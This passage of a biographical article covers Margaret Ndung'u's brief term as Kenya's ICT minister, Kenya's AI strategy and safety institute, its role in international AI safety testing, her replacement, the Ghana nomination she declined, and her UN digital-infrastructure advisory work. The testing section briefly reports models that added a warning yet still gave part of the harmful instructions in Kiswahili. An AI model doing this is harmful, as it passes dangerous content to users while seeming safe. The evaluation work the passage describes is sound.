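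The strategy and the speech are more alike on regulation. The ministry planned to begin with "soft" regulation and to test rules in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under supervision. It would write an AI act only "as AI matures in Kenya". This order keeps early compliance costs low, as Ndung'u had wanted. But KEPSA's members and others in the consultation had reasons to ask for the same thing, so the idea may not have come from her.

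Ndung'u headed the ministry for most of the second half of 2024, so she was formally responsible for its work on the draft. The clearest evidence of her own role is in the acknowledgments of the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025). John Tanui, the Principal Secretary for ICT, thanks "our Cabinet Secretary" and adds, "Her support has been essential in guiding this process." Kabogo, who signed the foreword, is a man, so "her" probably refers to Ndung'u, and Tanui may have written the passage before the handover. Such thanks are customary and don't identify any particular decision she made. It is fair to say that she oversaw and supported the drafting, but not that she wrote the strategy or originated any item in it.

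### The proposed safety institute

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests AI systems and studies their risks. Item 5.2.3 of the January draft proposed to "develop a national AI risk and safety institute". The draft also included plans for Kenyan safety standards and for checks that AI products meet them. An institute with the means to run its own tests could reduce the dependence on foreign evidence that Orembo describes.

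The final strategy kept the item in the same words and added safety audits to the planned checks, but it set no separate measure of progress for the institute. The indicator for this group of projects is the number of safety and ethics policies and regulations adopted, so the government could meet it without opening an institute. *Kenya's Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan*, by CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, says only that Kenya will "potentially" develop one.

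A Kenyan team works under a similar name. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, call it Kenya AISI, short for AI Safety Institute. They report that it has permanent staff and a multi-year mandate, but they found no public record of computing power reserved for it. The team took part in an international test in February 2025, a month before Kabogo launched the strategy, so it was not simply a product of item 5.2.3.

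Accounts of what the government did next give no sign of a separate institute. In *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, CIPIT describes the following steps in 2026:

- The cabinet set up a standing committee on AI on 30 June to coordinate policy across ministries.
- A draft policy on AI and emerging technologies proposed a steering committee, a statutory council and a secretariat in the ICT ministry.
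- A separate draft policy dealt with data governance.
- An AI Bill would turn some of the government's plans into binding law.

Kabogo had promised at the launch to send Parliament an AI Bill within four months, but the bill CIPIT discusses dates from 2026. According to EY (2026), it would create an independent AI Commissioner and set extra requirements for high-risk systems. EY still described the bill as a proposal in June. A commissioner could demand evidence about a system's safety but would need someone able to assess that evidence.

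The policy was also unfinished. iAfrica reported that the process began in late 2025 and that the ministry was leading it with KICTANet and British support. In September 2026, Kimaiyo's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* still described the policy as forthcoming. The OECD's database entry, *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* (2026), records that nobody had yet evaluated the strategy.

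By December 2026, Kenya had a working AI safety team. It is unclear whether the government regards that team as the institute it promised or still intends to build a larger one.

### The international network

The Kenyan team's main documented work has been with other countries. Kenya and nine other members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, while Ndung'u was in office. Kenya was the only African member, alongside Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the network promised to cooperate on research, testing and guidance, and to share information and tools with countries at every level of development (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Members could take part through "government mandated offices" as well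 as institutes, so Kenya did not need a full institute to join.

Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy for technology, represented the country. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* and Mabonga's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* describe his role but don't mention Ndung'u. Ruto had appointed him in March 2024, according to Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, five months before Ndung'u entered the cabinet. Her ministry may have helped prepare Kenya's membership, but Thigo received the public credit.

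In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, both list Kenya as a member. Members completed their first shared guidance for outside evaluators around the time of the meeting. Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper on an open question in testing, but the account names none from Kenya.

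The network has published three joint tests, and Adan and colleagues went through the reports to see what each member did:

| Test | Kenya's recorded work | Who ran the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | None recorded by name | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Labelled answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis of them | Singapore, United Kingdom |
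| AI agents, July 2025 | Wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation; translated, labelled and analysed results | Singapore, United Kingdom |

Ndung'u had left office before the second and third tests.

Kenya's contribution to the language test in February 2025 shows why local testers matter. The test put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two models across ten languages. The Kenyan team reported in the Kiswahili section of *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) that the models often mixed Kiswahili with English and sometimes misread the question. At times a model attached a warning but still gave part of the harmful instructions. A tester who could not read Kiswahili might have seen the warning and passed the answer as safe.

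The July test covered AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. According to the Kenyan section of *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), some simulated users were openly malicious, while others meant no harm but gave risky or ambiguous instructions. Kenya was one of only two members outside the leading institutes to contribute new tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. Four members outside the leadership contributed substantially to the design, and Kenya was the only one with no record of running a model itself.

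Scoring was a particular weakness. The organisers used AI models to grade the agents, and these graders disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan reviewers were well placed to catch the Kiswahili errors but did not control the scoring system.

Adan and colleagues conclude that Kenya gained influence over the content of the tests but not control of the means to run them. They rely on published reports, which may leave out some of Kenya's work, and they cannot tell whether Kenya chose its role. Low income does not fully explain the division of labour, because there is also no record of Canada running models in any of the three tests.

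The joint tests come close to the knowledge sharing and joint development that Ndung'u asked for in New York, and Kenya's part in them grew quickly. To make members more independent, Adan and colleagues want each to have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of a test and be free to publish its results. They also warn that the credits technology companies give researchers for computing and model access usually expire and depend on the company's goodwill. The partnership Blinken announced in New York included such credits. These would let more Kenyans use and study AI, but a regulator could not rely on them for rechecking a system after its maker updates it.

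## Replacement, the declined Ghana post and work since

### The reshuffle and the end of the tenure

Ruto announced Ndung'u's replacement on 19 December 2024, just over four months after she took the oath. In a statement issued by Felix Koskei, the head of the public service, Ruto nominated William Kabogo, a former governor of Kiambu county, to the ICT ministry and Ndung'u as High Commissioner to Ghana, as Muriuki (2024) reported in *Kabogo, Mutahi Kagwe, Lee Kinyanjui nominated by President Ruto for CS positions*. Techweez counted Kabogo as the ministry's third Cabinet Secretary in five months.

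| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 December 2024 | Ruto nominates Kabogo to the ICT ministry and Ndung'u to Ghana |
| 28 December 2024 | News of Musalia Mudavadi's appointment as acting head of the ministry |
| 10 January 2025 | Ndung'u declines the Ghana post |
| 14 January 2025 | The Committee on Appointments hears Kabogo |
| 17 January 2025 | Kabogo takes the oath |
| 18 January 2025 | Mudavadi hands the ministry over to Kabogo |

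Official notices indicate that Ndung'u left office before January 2025, the end date in accounts that count her term up to Kabogo's arrival. When Ruto put Mudavadi, the Prime Cabinet Secretary, in temporary charge of the ministry, Koskei's notice described the cabinet changes as "effected" on 19 December and the posts as "vacant" (quoted in Oruta, 2024, *Ruto hands Mudavadi, Duale and Mvurya more roles in Cabinet*). The hearing schedule in Parliament of Kenya's *CS NOMINEES VETTING*, published before Kabogo's hearing, also calls Ndung'u the "immediate former" Cabinet Secretary.

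Ndung'u's tenure ended on 19 December, according to the government's own wording, after 133 days in office. She left before the ministry released its draft AI strategy for public comment. Some evidence suggests a slower departure. Owino (2024), in *Ruto demotes two Cabinet Secretaries, picks Uhuru men*, wrote on 20 December that the new ministers would replace Ndung'u and Andrew Karanja, the Cabinet Secretary for agriculture, once Parliament had approved them. News of the acting appointments came nine days after the reshuffle, and Ndung'u may have kept some of the ministry's work going in the meantime. But the government's wording is better evidence of the end date than a newspaper's expectation.

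Mudavadi, not Ndung'u, therefore handed over the ministry in January. K24 Digital and Olale's *Kabogo officially assumes ICT docket, urges responsible use of social media* (2025) date the ceremony at the ministry's headquarters to Saturday 18 January. A photo caption in The Standard's *Kabogo pledges to launch 1,450 digital hubs, safeguard AI* gives 17 January, the day Kabogo took the oath, but it also has the wrong year.

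### Why Ruto changed the minister

The government explained the reshuffle only in general terms. According to allAfrica, Koskei presented it as part of a wider effort to improve public services and said the changes would "strengthen the government's ability to serve Kenyans effectively". This explanation included no reason for moving Ndung'u in particular. Ruto had been just as vague in July, when he dismissed her predecessor.

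At the swearing-in of Kabogo, Mutahi Kagwe (agriculture) and Lee Kinyanjui (trade), Ruto praised all three for their "extensive experience in Executive and legislative work", according to the Office of the President of Kenya's *KABOGO, KINYANJUI, AND KAGWE TAKE OATH OF OFFICE*. He expected this experience to help them get government moving. Ndung'u had advised public bodies for years but had never sat in parliament or run a county. Ruto did not make the comparison himself, and he had known about her background when he chose her.

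Journalists attributed the changes to party politics. NTV Kenya's *Ruto names Kagwe, Kabogo and Lee Kinyanjui as CSs in Cabinet reshuffle* linked them to a meeting between Ruto and his predecessor, Uhuru Kenyatta, and counted the new ministers among Kenyatta's allies. The Standard's *Uhuru wins big in Ruto Cabinet shuffle on return of familiar faces* took the same view in its headline. On this reading, Ruto needed cabinet seats for a political agreement, and Ndung'u and Karanja, whom Owino called "little-known personalities", were easy to move because neither had a following.

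This is opinion, though the timing and the choice of replacements support it. In both ministries, a former politician replaced a newcomer whom Ruto had appointed only that summer. Some of the new ministers fit the label of Kenyatta ally better than others. Kagwe had served in Kenyatta's cabinet, whereas Kabogo had left Kenyatta's Jubilee Party in 2017 after losing its nomination for governor. Even if the motive was political, the government may also have been dissatisfied with Ndung'u's work, though it neither said so nor denied it.

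A dispute over policy looks less likely. Ruto told Kabogo that he was responsible for delivering the 100,000 km of fibre, the target Ndung'u had inherited from Owalo, and the plan for 1,450 digital hubs also stayed in place. Kabogo's pledges included putting all government services online, strengthening the data protection office and creating a framework for social media use, according to Kenya News Agency's *Kabogo pledges to drive Kenya's digital transformation agenda*. Data protection had also been on Ndung'u's list.

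News reports described her move differently. The Standard wrote that Ruto had "sacked" her, Owino described her as "demoted", and allAfrica used the word "redeployed". NTV Kenya called the diplomatic nomination a "soft landing". She lost her cabinet seat, and the post in Ghana still needed Parliament's approval.

### The Ghana nomination

The circular quoted in The Eastleigh Voice's *Ababu Namwamba nominated as Kenya's UN envoy in mini-reshuffle* cites Article 132(2)(e) of the constitution as the basis for the nomination. As with a cabinet post, the appointment needed the National Assembly's approval.

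This time the Departmental Committee on Defence, Intelligence and Foreign Relations, which vets nominees for diplomatic posts, was due to hold the hearing. Parliament gave the public until 3 January to submit sworn objections. Nominees also faced much the same checks by public bodies as in August.

The committee expected her at 9 a.m. on 10 January 2025, ahead of Karanja, whom Ruto had nominated as ambassador to Brazil. She sent a letter instead, which the committee's chair, Nelson Koech, read out. She wrote that she could not take up the post because of "personal and compelling family matters", as Mbuthia (2025) reported in *Former ICT CS Margaret Ndung'u declines Ruto's nomination as High Commissioner to Ghana*.

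The letter dates the nomination to 19 November 2024. This is almost certainly a mistake for 19 December, the date of Koskei's statement, since Ndung'u was still running the ministry in November.

Because Ndung'u withdrew before the hearing, the committee never questioned her and the Assembly never voted on her nomination. She was a nominee for about three weeks and never served as High Commissioner, so profiles that list Ghana among her posts are wrong.

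She was the second person to refuse the job, after Victor Mogaka Kemosi, a former MP for West Mugirango, turned it down in April 2024. Koech remarked that the posting seemed jinxed. Kenya eventually sent Shem Shahilidza Amadi, a retired colonel. He presented his credentials to President John Mahama on 19 September 2025, according to *HIS EXCELLENCY THE PRESIDENT OF THE REPUBLIC OF GHANA RECEIVES THE LETTERS*, from Ghana's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

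### The UN's safeguards for digital public infrastructure

Ndung'u's best-documented work since then is with the United Nations. On 31 July 2025, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) announced that she had joined the Strategic Advisory Board of its initiative on safeguards for digital public infrastructure (DPI). DPI means shared digital systems, such as identity, payments and data exchange, that governments and companies build services on.

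Sharing a system saves money but spreads the damage when something goes wrong. Suppose a government requires the same digital ID for cash benefits, hospital treatment and buying a SIM card. A labourer whose worn fingerprints the scanner cannot read may lose access to all three, whereas a mistake at a benefits office would have affected only the cash benefits. A leak from the ID database could also expose people who had never used some of the connected services.

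The UN technology envoy's office and UNDP began work on the safeguards in September 2023 and released the first version of their framework a year later. The *Universal DPI Safeguards Hub* lists 13 kinds of risk that the framework covers. Some are direct harms to people, including discrimination, exclusion, unequal access and disempowerment. Others are social conditions that make harm more likely, such as weak institutions, weak rule of law and public distrust of digital systems.

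The framework sets out 18 principles to address these risks. The nine foundational principles include doing no harm, excluding nobody and giving people an effective remedy when a system fails them. The framework turns the principles into about 300 recommended processes and practices, sorted by who should act (governments, regulators, technology providers, donors or advocates) and by project stage, from first idea to maintenance.

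A government that is still considering a digital ID, for example, should compare it with other policies on cost, inclusiveness and possible side effects. Once the system is running, its operators should keep channels open for feedback and audits. The framework also advises civil society groups to document cases where a system fails marginalised people, and to go to court over them if necessary.

One recommendation is to support digital literacy and safety so that people have both "equitable access and effective use" of the infrastructure. This is very close to Ndung'u's argument in her doctoral research in Nairobi that access does not automatically lead to use. The same problem could arise with a digital ID, since a household may have the card but lack the phone, skills or confidence to claim a service with it.

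The framework consists of guidelines, so a government can follow the convenient ones and ignore the rest. This matters most for the recommendations that limit the government itself, such as publishing how a system works or helping people challenge it. Much therefore depends on persuading countries to adopt the safeguards, which is part of the advisory board's task.

### Member of the board or member of staff?

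News reports in August 2025 differed on Ndung'u's new role. Kenyans.co.ke reported in *Ex-ICT CS Margaret Ndung'u Joins Global Advisory Board on Digital Safeguards* that she had got a job as "Senior Researcher & Digital Policy Specialist" to the board, and Kimani (2025) gave a similar account in *Former ICT CS Margaret Nyambura named senior researcher in UN-backed initiative*. But Sama (2025) reported in *Former ICT CS Margaret Ndung'u Appointed to UN Tech Board* that she had secured a seat on the board.

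Ndung'u is a member of the DPI Safeguards Strategic Advisory Board. The confusion about her role seems to come from the punctuation of UNDP's announcement. Kenyans.co.ke quotes UNDP as thrilled to introduce Ndung'u, "Senior Researcher & Digital Policy Specialist to the DPI Safeguards Strategic Advisory Board", which reads like a job title. Nairobi Leo quotes the same sentence with a comma after "Specialist", so that the title describes her profession and UNDP is introducing her to the board. The description fits, since she had been senior research manager of a project on gender justice in African science and technology before joining the cabinet.

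The next sentence of the announcement also supports this reading. It says Ndung'u "provides strategic advice" on adopting, implementing and developing the framework, which is the board's purpose. HapaKenya (2025) lists her among the board's nine members, and she wrote on LinkedIn that she felt honoured to join the others "on" the board.

The board advises the initiative on its direction, governance and partnerships, supports work in individual countries and publicises the framework. NIIS, a Nordic institute whose chief executive also sits on the board, describes the board's guidance as independent. Other members include Muhammadou Kah, the Gambia's ambassador in Geneva, a Brazilian government official, the head of a Latin American open data organisation, and a director at the Asian Development Bank. Kah and Ndung'u are the only members from African countries.

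Executives from Amazon Web Services and Mastercard also sit on the board. Their companies know how to run very large systems, but they also sell services to governments and stand to gain if more countries build this kind of infrastructure. Such advisers may find it harder to recommend a simpler system or none at all, though under the framework governments should consider both options. The board needs members who will raise those options, and Ndung'u's research on people whom technology had failed to reach prepared her well to do so.

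Her stated aim was to spread knowledge of the framework through her national, continental and international networks. The initiative has since concentrated on putting it into practice. In September 2025, Gill, Opp and Nordhaug announced an accelerator to help countries apply the safeguards (*Putting safeguards into action*, 2025). A year later the UN invited applications for working groups on financing, governance and technical safeguards. CADE's *Applications open for 2026–2027 DPI Safeguards Working Groups* describes a ten-month process to produce practical guidance. It is unclear what part Ndung'u has played in the accelerator or the working groups.

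### Other work since the cabinet

Ndung'u, who had recently run a ministry responsible for telecommunications, joined the Global Network Initiative in 2025, according to the organization. The initiative is an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors concerned with free expression and privacy. Its members work on questions such as how a company should respond when a government orders it to block content or hand over users' data.

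The same profile names her as a Senior Associate of Research ICT Africa and its lead Kenya partner, so she has either returned to the network or never fully left it. She co-wrote the *After Access* report on Africa after the pandemic, which appeared in 2025. Its survey dates from 2022 and 2023, so some of the work must have come before her time in the cabinet.

She also sits on the Digital Innovation Board of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The board guides the strategy of an alliance that promotes innovation and entrepreneurship in digital development, and speaks for the alliance internationally (ITU, *Board Members*). Ndung'u may have joined while still a minister. Her predecessor, Eliud Owalo, became a member in February 2024 while in office (TechMoran, 2024), and the seat may have passed to her with the ministry.

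Her connection with the Internet Governance Forum has also continued since she left the Cabinet. The forum's website has a profile of Ndung'u as a former Cabinet Secretary, though the profile does not mention a particular session or paper.
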